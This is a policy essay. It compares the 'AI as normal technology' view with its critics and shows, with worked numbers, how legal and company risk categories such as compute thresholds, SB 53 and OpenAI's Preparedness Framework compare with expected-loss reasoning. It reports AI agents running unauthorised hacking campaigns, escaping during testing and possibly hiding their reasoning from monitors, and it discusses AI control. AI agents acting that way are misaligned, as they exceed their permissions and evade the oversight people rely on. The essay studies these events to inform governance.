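Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on expected harm alone. They think probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, and that nobody can reliably count the benefits people lose when a government restricts AI. They also think a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they don't know how anyone would quantify the harm of violating that principle. They want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong,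 and they sort resilience measures by that standard.

| Measures | Examples | If AI turns out not to be normal |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Building capacity | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Still useful |
| Specific defences | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Still useful |
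| Spreading access and power | Openly published models, competition, several regulators instead of one | Could make a superintelligent AI harder to control |

Only the last group of measures depends on whether AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend these measures too, but cautiously, and they want governments to be ready to change course.

In September 2025 they published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They deny that they sort technologies into "normal" and "abnormal" ones, and say "AI as Technology" might have been a better title. Their central claim is that a long chain of causes lies between a new capability and its effects on society, which gives people many chances to intervene. This is a claim about tractability, and someone could accept or reject it regardless of how unusual they think AI is.

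### Thompson's objection and the three marks

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praises the original essay as one of the wisest pieces he has seen about AI, but asks what happens if it's wrong. He argues that if AI systems started building better AI systems, they could develop dangerous abilities faster than laws and economies could adapt. He cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that this has a 60 percent chance of starting by 2028. Cars changed the world too, Thompson writes, but they didn't turn themselves into something more dangerous. He calls the debate over whether AI is normal "so much more than a war over a word" because he thinks the most urgent disputes about AI policy depend on it.

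Only subscribers can read the rest of his essay, so this paragraph relies on Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute. According to them, Thompson agrees that AI will change the job market slowly but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops abilities that even its developers don't expect, and that this justifies "extraordinary" rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They quote him as saying he can understand either treating AI as normal and letting Nvidia, the American chipmaker, export powerful chips to China, or treating it as abnormal and imposing the extraordinary rules. They complain that he is vague about what those rules would be.

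Kapoor and Narayanan themselves fit neither of Thompson's two plans. They class AI as normal but call American export controls on chips a modest intervention that reasonable people can disagree about. If everyone did fit one of the plans, classing AI as normal or not would settle a good deal of policy.

Since Thompson doesn't define an extraordinary intervention, they propose three marks of one. Such an intervention is precautionary, meaning it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but haven't yet seen. It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. It also bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration. An intervention can have some of these marks without the others, and the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

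Kapoor and Narayanan point out that these marks apply to interventions against any powerful technology. An emergency ban on selling kitchen knives, meant to prevent stabbings, would have all three. Here is how the marks seem to apply to four ways of dealing with AI.

| Intervention | Precautionary | Burdens people not directly responsible | Bypasses normal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order against releasing a model that criminals could misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
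| Licensing law to prevent the same misuse | Yes | Yes | No |
| Licensing law to stop developers losing control of their own agents | Yes | No | No |
| Liability for damage a developer's agents do | No | No | No |

Even if the two licensing laws had identical wording, the first would need a stronger justification, because it burdens developers to prevent other people's crimes, while the second makes them prevent harm they would cause themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply is mostly about misuse, because Thompson's examples were about misuse. Their second mark therefore doesn't count against a licence aimed at the danger Bourgon described to the Canadian committee.

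The marks also take into account how a policy is imposed, which a simple comparison of losses can miss. Even if two policies would prevent the same harm at the same financial cost, people could reasonably object more to the one imposed by emergency order. That is a reason to treat the policies differently, but not a reason to treat two risks differently when the same policy would deal with both.

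### What restriction costs and how long it lasts

Kapoor and Narayanan make their main argument against nonproliferation by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Keeping those weapons from spreading has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Nuclear nonproliferation has been at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck because the main techniques are public, rival states can catch up within months, and models that anyone can download lag the best private ones by a few months at most.

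A government that wanted to hold back a capability for longer would have to go further. It might need to restrict downloadable models, approve each new release and perhaps control where researchers could travel. It would also face the same demand with the next powerful digital technology. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. A lasting ban would have harmed the public far more than anyone could have estimated at the time.

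Every step of this argument concerns the drawbacks or effectiveness of restrictions. Someone who thinks AI is unlike any earlier technology has just as much reason to doubt a ban that fails after four months. If AI needed some rare material, a restriction might work well even if AI were a normal technology.

A short delay can still be valuable. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals with a new hacking capability would do $1 billion of damage a month until defenders finished repairing the software it threatens. The defenders learn of the capability as soon as its developer discovers it, and the repairs take 18 months.

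| Policy | Months in which criminals can use it | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 18 | $18 billion |
| Restriction that holds for 4 months | 14 | $14 billion |
| Funding that halves the repair time | 9 | $9 billion |
| Both | 5 | $5 billion |

The restriction saves $4 billion with or without the extra funding, so it is worth having if it costs less than that. But if the defenders don't start their repairs until the restriction fails, it postpones the damage and saves nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that well-run testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

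In the example, the danger comes from people who get hold of a model after its developer has finished it. If the developer's own agents do the damage, keeping the model away from everyone else does not delay the harm. A government worried about that would have to restrict what the developer does.

The AI Futures Project wants restrictions of this kind. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and quickly become superintelligent. The group replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving corporate ones alone, and thinks hardly anyone does. It says most real proposals would regulate companies or have countries agree to slow down together. It also doubts that spreading AI widely makes governments better able to respond to surprises, since a government could cut off a terrorist group's money more easily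 with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

The group also thinks that giving defenders powerful AI fails against misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against the intent of their developer or user. If the defenders' systems are as misaligned as the attackers', the two could make a deal and ignore the people they are supposed to serve. This is a good objection to relying on AI for defence, but it has less force against defences that don't use AI, such as checking who orders dangerous biological materials.

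Those checks show why resilience appeals to people who can't agree on probabilities. They work whether or not a bioterrorist had help from AI. Suppose a screening programme costs $5 million a year and prevents $4 million of harm that has nothing to do with AI. It is worth having if it also prevents at least $1 million of harm from AI, and even a sceptic might accept that it does.

The weakness of resilience is that a government has to carry it out. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that official efforts have been underwhelming. Legislators have to provide the money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies have to improve their own defences. A president acting alone can restrict an AI company, and Kapoor and Narayanan think this is part of the appeal of restriction. They still prefer to fix the ordinary process of government, because people will need it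 for later technologies as well.

Resilience has a real benefit, but "AI as Normal Technology" judges restriction by what governments could enforce, and it should likewise judge resilience by what governments will probably do. If a resilience programme would prevent 60 percent of a harm but has only a one-in-four chance of being carried out, it prevents 15 percent on average. A licence that reliably prevented 30 percent would prevent twice as much.

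Some people who think AI is abnormal also favour resilience. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are deeply wrong about AI but may be right about policy, because AI's abnormality makes it especially important not to slow down work on defence. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) starts from a catastrophic loss of control and separates cases where people could regain control at extreme cost from cases where they never could. For the second group, it calls for immediate investment in resilience, to leave an AI system fewer ways to attack.

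### Setting aside "speculative" risks

Narayanan and Kapoor do use one category that could change policy by itself. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that people don't know whether its true probability is zero, and that further research could settle this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would do little to show whether one will happen.

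The AI Futures Project takes this as advice to pay such risks less attention, though it grants that the essay never says this directly. It first objects that the category is incoherent, because forecasts of nuclear war vary widely too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter at 40 percent or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Learning unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, could change those forecasts as much as new research could change a forecast about AI. The group concedes that AI is the harder case, but calls this "more a matter of degree than a sharp qualitative difference".

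The group adds that Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will erode social trust, and nobody has a precise model of that risk either. If the lack of a precise model is a reason to set a risk aside, it should apply to both risks.

The second objection is that the category leads to bad decisions even if it makes sense. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated its growth and expected a pandemic. Others noted that this required unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily outside China, and they relied on the world usually not changing much. The AI Futures Project thinks the second group mistakenly acted as if great uncertainty meant safety. One correct prediction of a pandemic proves little about speculative fears in general, and the AI Futures Project also mentions the 1910 panic over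 Halley's Comet, which proved unfounded. Its advice for both cases is to weigh the risks and benefits with the best judgement available.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls AI abnormal but defends the ordinary comparison of risks and benefits. This is odd, because the people it replies to call AI normal yet say that the comparison doesn't work for AI.

The category is more useful for separating dangers that a government can learn more about in time from those it can't. Suppose two dangers each have a 2 percent chance of costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $20 billion, and a government could fully prevent either for $15 billion. For the first danger, a $100 million study would show for certain whether the disaster is coming, in time to prevent it. For the second, nobody can learn anything more. The government should spend the $15 billion on the second danger now. For the first,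 it should pay for the study and spend the $15 billion only if the study finds that the disaster is coming, for an average total cost of $400 million.

The speculative danger therefore needs a different response because research can change the decision. An expected-loss calculation shows this as long as "study first" is one of the options. It also shows that the government should treat both dangers alike if the study would finish too late for anyone to act. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals, which make reducing uncertainty a major goal of policy, fit this reading better than the one their critics attack, but they haven't confirmed it. In AI as Normal Technology, they say the critics mostly talk past them, and they decline to answer point by point.

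### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors. It grew out of a workshop that July, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the five authors together and wrote the first draft.

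Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They define strong AGI as systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if somebody built and deployed it in the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it any time soon.

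So the two camps use the same classification and disagree about when a system will cross the line. They also share a long list of policies:

- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test systems during training as well as at the end.
- Governments should hire enough experts to follow what the industry is doing.
- Today's AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
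- Everyone should treat any AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly.

Most of this overlap doesn't show that the label is irrelevant to policy, because the two camps class today's AI in the same way and may agree on policy for that reason. A better test is a policy for a future that they see differently. Both camps want governments to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself inside a company. *AI 2027* predicts rapid self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to slow it down, but they want the same information to reach people outside the companies.

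Differences in what policies cost can explain why people with such different forecasts agree on some measures and fight over others. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion. An auditing law that costs $100 million a year and cuts the risk by 5 percent is worth having if the yearly chance of disaster is above one in 5,000. A halt that gives up $500 billion of benefits a year and cuts the risk by 80 percent is worth having only if that chance is above one in 16. A legislator who puts the yearly chance at one in 1,000 and another who puts it at one in ten should both vote for audits, but only the second should vote for the halt. These figures are invented, and neither camp supplied any like them, but the camps' actual agreements and disagreements seem to follow a similar pattern.

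The two sides disagree about alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think that monitoring, limits on access and other controls can keep people safe from a system whose aims nobody can trust. *AI 2027* agrees for weaker systems but expects these controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The AI Futures Project compares the problem to that of a spy agency, which can have excellent computer security and still has to worry that its own staff work for the enemy.

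Whether a particular control would stop a particular system is a question about how well the control works. If monitoring prevented 90 percent of the harm from today's agents but only 5 percent of the harm from strong AGI, a government would have to change its plans, and it could fairly call strong AGI "abnormal" as shorthand for the reason. But the government couldn't tell from that label alone that monitoring was the control that failed, because others, such as a physical limit on the number of AI chips, might still work.

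The line between normal and strong AGI is also blurrier than the joint essay first suggests. The five say that normal AI can't operate alone for long periods. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents pursued an unauthorised hacking campaign for days, though nobody would say they could do virtually everything the best humans can. The *AI 2027* authors allowed for this in a note saying that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI. A government can require a way to stop long unsupervised runs automatically without first deciding which side of the line the agents are on.

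### After the breaches of July 2026

The breaches revived the disagreement over alignment and outside control, as The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* notes. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, Princeton researchers Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, their longest piece on safety since the original essay. They say they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

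The second admission matters most for their theory. A year earlier, their guide had said that risks arise when companies deploy AI, "not when it is developed", and that this gives society time to act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so most of the institutions meant to intervene between development and deployment could not do so.

Their view of control has also changed. In September 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without alignment didn't seem particularly hard and needed no scientific breakthrough. In September 2026 they still say known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and they still expect extra money to do more good if spent on control than on alignment. But they now say that controlling AI agents "is not a solved problem", and that control will keep up with more capable agents only if people invest enough in research.

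They also want new policies that would make AI companies liable for what their agents do and set standards for how the companies organise themselves, partly to slow them down. In 2025 they thought liability suited AI better than regulation in advance, but worried that it would discourage development. They also now list military AI, which the original essay left out, among the specific risks that need defences.

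They have kept the word "normal" throughout, so two of the label's most prominent defenders changed their policies because they revised their estimates of what companies would do and how hard control would be. Two people are a small sample, and both have a book and a newsletter built on the label, which gives them a reason to keep it even if their beliefs change. But the change in their policies is hard to explain if those policies followed from the classification.

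The label may still affect how people read new evidence. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, AI safety researchers saw the breaches mainly as an alignment failure that will get worse as agents become better at hiding their reasoning, while security professionals mostly blamed careless companies. Kapoor and Narayanan think both have a point, but they call the breaches primarily a security story and reject the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic.

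They also count the breaches as support for their view that AI's dangers grow gradually. Agents misbehaved in public, and the public reacted strongly, while the agents were still far from capable of serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because clumsy agents are easier to catch. Anthropic's earliest breach went unnoticed for about three months even though the agents involved weren't especially careful, and a breach by more skilful agents might never have been noticed.

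Better evidence would come from companies that take the known precautions and then check whether agents still escape. If agents rarely escape, the security professionals were largely right. The escape at OpenAI on 20 September, six days after Kapoor and Narayanan's essay appeared, was mixed evidence, because the new monitoring detected the agent quickly but staff were slow to stop it.

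## Laws and company policies in which the category itself triggers duties

Kapoor and Narayanan could keep the word "normal" and still change their policies, because nothing obliges researchers to act on a label. Companies often must act on one, because statutes attach duties to legal categories. A classification can therefore change what a company must do even if the estimate of harm stays the same.

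### A compute line in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) and heavier duties on providers of models "with systemic risk". Under the Act's definition, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that risk must be specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities", have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

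Experts could disagree about whether a new model fits those words, so the Act adds a numerical threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026, officials presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

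A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations times the number of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) times the number of tokens (the short pieces of text it learns from). Suppose two companies each train a model with 100 billion parameters, using the same method and the same kind of text. The first uses 16.5 trillion tokens, which takes 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The second uses 16.8 trillion, which takes 1.008 × 10²⁵. Users would probably never notice a difference, but only the second model exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

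The second company must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to the recital that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. It must then test the model, partly by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* says the company can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice or a European standard, or by satisfying the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The first company has none of these duties unless the Commission decides that its model belongs in the class anyway.

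The second company can also contest the presumption. To do so, it would have to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Grotto and his co-authors wanted the other side to bear the burden of proof.

The two models have the same expected harm, so if the extra duties are justified for one, they are justified for the other. The law therefore treats one of them wrongly. But if legislators have set the threshold where the duties are only just justified, this mistake does almost no damage. The serious mistakes involve models whose compute is a poor guide to their danger. A company that finds a more efficient training method might build an equally dangerous model with half the operations and stay well below the threshold.

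The Commission must update the threshold when necessary to keep up with such improvements. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that membership of the class may change as the most advanced models improve and as society adapts to them. The legal category therefore depends on society's resilience as well as the nature of the technology, and an unchanged model could leave the class because hospitals and power companies had improved their defences.

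### California's fifty people and a billion dollars

California defines its category by type of disaster. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of the listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that the definition excludes risks from information that is already public and from lawful activity by the federal government.

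The law also sets a compute threshold, ten times as high as the European one. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and a "large" frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages these risks and send summaries of some of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters.

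Risk A can't be a catastrophic risk under this definition because each strike costs only $10 million. Risk B is well above the size threshold if the loss is to property. Lawyers could dispute whether a one-in-a-million chance is "material", but the definition sets no minimum probability. So a developer could owe duties for B that it doesn't owe for A, even though the expected harm is $10 million a year for both.

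Because of the single-incident condition, the less harmful of two models can be the one that meets the size test. A model that contributed to one accident with 51 deaths would meet it, while a model that contributed to ten accidents with 20 deaths each would not, though those accidents killed almost four times as many people.

Legislators might defend California's $1 billion threshold by pointing out that the victims of smaller accidents can sue a firm that is able to pay. That is a good reason to treat large accidents differently from small ones, but it doesn't justify drawing the line at $1 billion, because a firm worth $50 billion could pay for an accident fifty times as costly.

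The 50-person threshold is a legislative choice. An early analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee gives the number as more than 100, and a later Assembly analysis gives it as more than 50. New York legislators worded the probability differently. In the version of the RAISE Act that the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes, harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That phrase would exclude Risk B, which is very unlikely to happen in any given century.

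### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" level

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), comes closer than either law to making new duties depend on a difference in kind. A model reaches the "High" capability level if it significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if there is a real chance that it opens up a "qualitatively new" way of causing such harm, one without a close precedent. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and for one that reaches Critical it also needs them during development, even if it never plans a release.

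In cybersecurity, a model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new type of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Skilled people already find and exploit such flaws. A model would differ in how many systems it could attack and how little help it would need, which are both matters of degree.

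On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, the first model to do so. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

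Experts also had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra took over a computer when the browser opened a web page, and in the operating system it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

A working attack is fairly strong evidence of ability, since a model can't fake one even if it recognises that it is being tested. But the published examples involve a browser and an operating system, while the first criterion requires "many" critical systems. OpenAI had to judge whether the evidence as a whole was enough.

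OpenAI restricted Astra in several ways that summer, and only some of the restrictions followed from the Critical level.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Two-week pause in some training, including some of Astra's | The Hugging Face breach |
| 7 August | Pause in Astra work without stricter controls; monitoring of all its uses as an agent | It could not rule out Critical capability |
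| Until 28 August | Hold on a large training run for future versions | New safety and security requirements for training |
| September release | Advanced cybersecurity work limited to a small group of testers at first; monitoring whenever customers' agents use tools | Astra's Critical cybersecurity capability |

OpenAI paused work on Astra in August, more than three weeks before the formal designation. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company acted once it could not "rule out" the Critical level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that the framework required safeguards even for internal use. The category therefore changed what OpenAI did, but most of the change in development came when OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical.

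These precautions had drawbacks that an expected-loss calculation would have to count. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

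The framework's strictest requirement had little effect. Under it, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On the day it announced Astra's Critical designation, OpenAI also said it believed the model's safeguards were sufficient, so the requirement caused no pause. OpenAI released Astra two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists Astra's safeguards but gives no general Critical standard that an outsider could check them against.

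OpenAI also wrote the rule, applied it and began rewriting it as Astra approached the threshold. Its leaders can reject the internal safety group's recommendations. If a rival releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Coggins and colleagues (2025) compared what the framework permits with what it claims and concluded that reducing AI risk will take stronger governance than company self-regulation.

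### A ban with no exception for small risks

The Delaney Clause of 1958, part of American food law, attached a much blunter consequence to a category. Regardless of dose or benefit, no food additive could count as safe if appropriate tests showed that it caused cancer in people or animals.

In 1988, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to make an exception to the Delaney Clause, which bans cancer-causing additives in processed foods. It continued to allow four pesticides in these foods after finding that they caused cancer, because it judged the risk "de minimis", or too small to matter. The Ninth Circuit overturned that decision in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), holding that the agency had no discretion once it had found that an additive caused cancer.

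The EPA warned the court that a strict reading of the clause could ban some pesticides while allowing others that caused more cancer. The clause covered a pesticide in processed food only if processing raised its concentration above the limit for the raw food. Suppose, with invented figures, that pesticide X gives each consumer a lifetime cancer risk of one in 10 million and concentrates when grapes become raisins, while pesticide Y gives a risk of one in 100,000 and doesn't concentrate. Among 100 million consumers, X would cause 10 cancers and Y would cause 1,000. The clause would ban X but allow Y, and if farmers switched to Y, there would be 990 more cancers.

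The judges replied that Congress would have to change the law if it wanted a more sensible one. The Supreme Court left their ruling in place. The Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reports that at least 32 pesticides were at risk of a ban, and that William Reilly, a former head of the EPA, also feared that worse pesticides would replace low-risk ones. The ban could spread to raw food too because, according to the GAO, Congress's auditing office, the EPA had a policy of cancelling a pesticide's permission for raw food if it could not get permission for processed food.

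The clause had made more sense in 1958, when scientists told Congress that they could not determine a safe dose of a substance that caused cancer. Representative James Delaney was also reacting to the Food and Drug Administration's decision to allow small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer. He wanted a rule that officials could not weaken one substance at a time.

As scientists became better at estimating small risks, the flat ban became harder to defend. Cross's *The Consequences of Consensus* describes how the Food Quality Protection Act of August 1996 exempted pesticide residues from the clause. Congress instead required "reasonable certainty" that a residue will do no harm. The ban still covers other additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew permission for the dye Red No. 3 under the parallel clause for colourings because it caused cancer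 in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism doesn't occur in humans.

### MetLife and the likelihood of distress

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council and let it designate nonbank companies whose "material financial distress" could threaten the American financial system. The Federal Reserve supervises designated companies and holds them to stricter financial requirements. The council designated MetLife, a large insurer, in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington set the designation aside.

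The council had assumed that MetLife was in distress and then asked what damage would follow. Collyer pointed out that the council had promised in its published guidance to consider how vulnerable a company was to distress. The council had dropped that step without admitting the change. She also found that it had assumed large losses for other firms without properly estimating them.

Collyer's other main reason was that the council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. She relied on a 2015 Supreme Court decision about power-plant emissions, which had faulted the EPA for ignoring cost when it decided whether regulation was appropriate. She added that very high costs could make a company more likely to fail.

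How likely a company is to collapse can decide whether supervising it is worthwhile. Suppose two insurers would each cost the country $100 billion if they collapsed, and supervising either one costs $50 million a year and halves its chance of collapse. If the first has a one-in-50 chance of collapsing each year, supervision prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year. If the second has a one-in-5,000 chance, supervision prevents only $10 million a year and isn't worth its cost. A category based only on how much harm a collapse would cause would include both insurers.

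But Collyer did not hold that every legal category needs an expected-harm calculation. The council had to use its discretion reasonably and explain any departure from its guidance because it had discretion in the first place, whereas Congress had left the EPA none in *Les v. Reilly*.

In 2019 the council promised to start considering a company's likelihood of distress and doing a cost–benefit analysis before designating it. The council dropped both requirements in 2023.

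### When a crude rule has the lower expected loss

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules versus Standards* gives the usual economic account of how lawmakers should choose between the two. Under a rule, lawmakers decide what is allowed before anyone acts, for example by banning speeds above 55 miles an hour. Under a standard, such as a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed, a court or official decides afterwards. Rules take more work to write because lawmakers have to study the question in advance, but they are easier to apply and make it easier for people to find out what the law requires. A rule is therefore better when the same question comes up often, and a standard is better when cases are rare and varied.

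On this reasoning, the most advanced AI models seem suited to a standard. The European Commission says only a handful of companies develop them, and reviewing each model thoroughly would cost little compared with training it. A compute threshold is more useful for excluding the many smaller models that officials have no time to review.

Suppose, using invented figures, that companies train 1,000 general-purpose models a year. Twenty are dangerous enough that imposing the extra duties would save $20 million per model after costs. Imposing them on any other model would waste $3 million. A full review costs $2 million per model and always correctly identifies whether the duties are worth imposing. Checking whether a model exceeds the compute threshold costs $20,000, and 18 of the dangerous models and 12 of the others exceed it.

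| Approach | Cost of deciding | Cost of mistakes | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra duties for anyone | $0 | $400 million | $400 million |
| Full review of every model | $2 billion | $0 | $2 billion |
| Compute line alone | $20 million | $76 million | $96 million |
| Compute line, with a right to contest | $44 million | $40 million | $84 million |

The last row assumes that only the developers of the 12 safe models contest the presumption. Reviewing every model is the most accurate option but the worst overall, because the reviews cost far more than the mistakes they prevent. An analyst who cares only about expected loss should choose the compute line with a right to contest, which resembles the European system. But if the duties would save more than about $1 billion for each dangerous model, reviewing every model becomes the better choice, because the loss from the two dangerous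 models that the line misses would exceed the cost of the reviews.

Rules also leave developers less room to argue with officials. In the earlier example, a licence to reduce Risk B costs $2 million a year and prevents $3 million of harm. If a developer persuades an official that B's probability is one in two million rather than one in a million, the licence will seem to prevent only $1.5 million of harm, and the official will drop it. Developers know more about their systems than officials do and can spend more on the argument. They will find it much harder to dispute how many operations a training run took. Delaney wanted this kind of protection against another case like Aramite.

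A company can use a threshold to bind itself in the same way. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, long before it had a valuable model that would reach the Critical level. But OpenAI could rewrite the framework whenever it chose, while the EPA had to wait for Congress. OpenAI has since relied more on case-by-case judgement. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass at each stage of development, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back when it needed more time to meet its standards. Case-by-case judgement lets the company respond to problems that no threshold covers, but makes its decisions harder for outsiders to predict or check.

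### Misclassification and gaming

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that categories can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. He was writing about risk matrices, grids that many companies and agencies use to rate a risk from its probability and severity. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and the grid divides each at 0.5. A risk with a probability of 0.51 and a severity of 0.51 is high on both scales, so it gets the top rating. A risk with a probability of 0.49 and a severity of 0.90 is high on only one, so it gets a middle rating. But the expected harm is 0.26 for the first and 0.44 for the second, so a manager who dealt with the top-rated risk first would start with the smaller one.

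The errors can be systematic. Suppose probability falls as severity rises, with the two always adding up to 0.75. A risk with severity 0.4 has probability 0.35 and expected harm 0.14, and the grid rates it low. A risk with severity 0.6 has probability 0.15 and expected harm 0.09, and the grid rates it medium. Every medium-rated risk here has a lower expected harm than every low-rated one, so picking risks at random would be better than following the grid. The more severe of Risks A and B is also the less likely, so a legislator comparing everyday AI failures with catastrophes should expect this pattern.

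Cox's criticism is strongest when an analyst already has the numbers. An analyst who knows that two probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 saves no work by relabeling them "high" and "low". Compute thresholds are easier to defend because officials usually don't have a good estimate of a model's expected harm, and getting one would be expensive. Klinke and Renn's classes fall in between, since an analyst has to rate a risk on several criteria before choosing a class.

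A threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Suppose a little more training would make a model worth $4 million more but take it over the European threshold, where the duties would cost its developer $10 million. The developer will stop short, so society loses $4 million of value, and the model is almost as dangerous as it would have been. California counts fine-tuning toward its threshold, so a developer can't avoid the duties by training a model to just below the threshold and calling the rest of the work something else.

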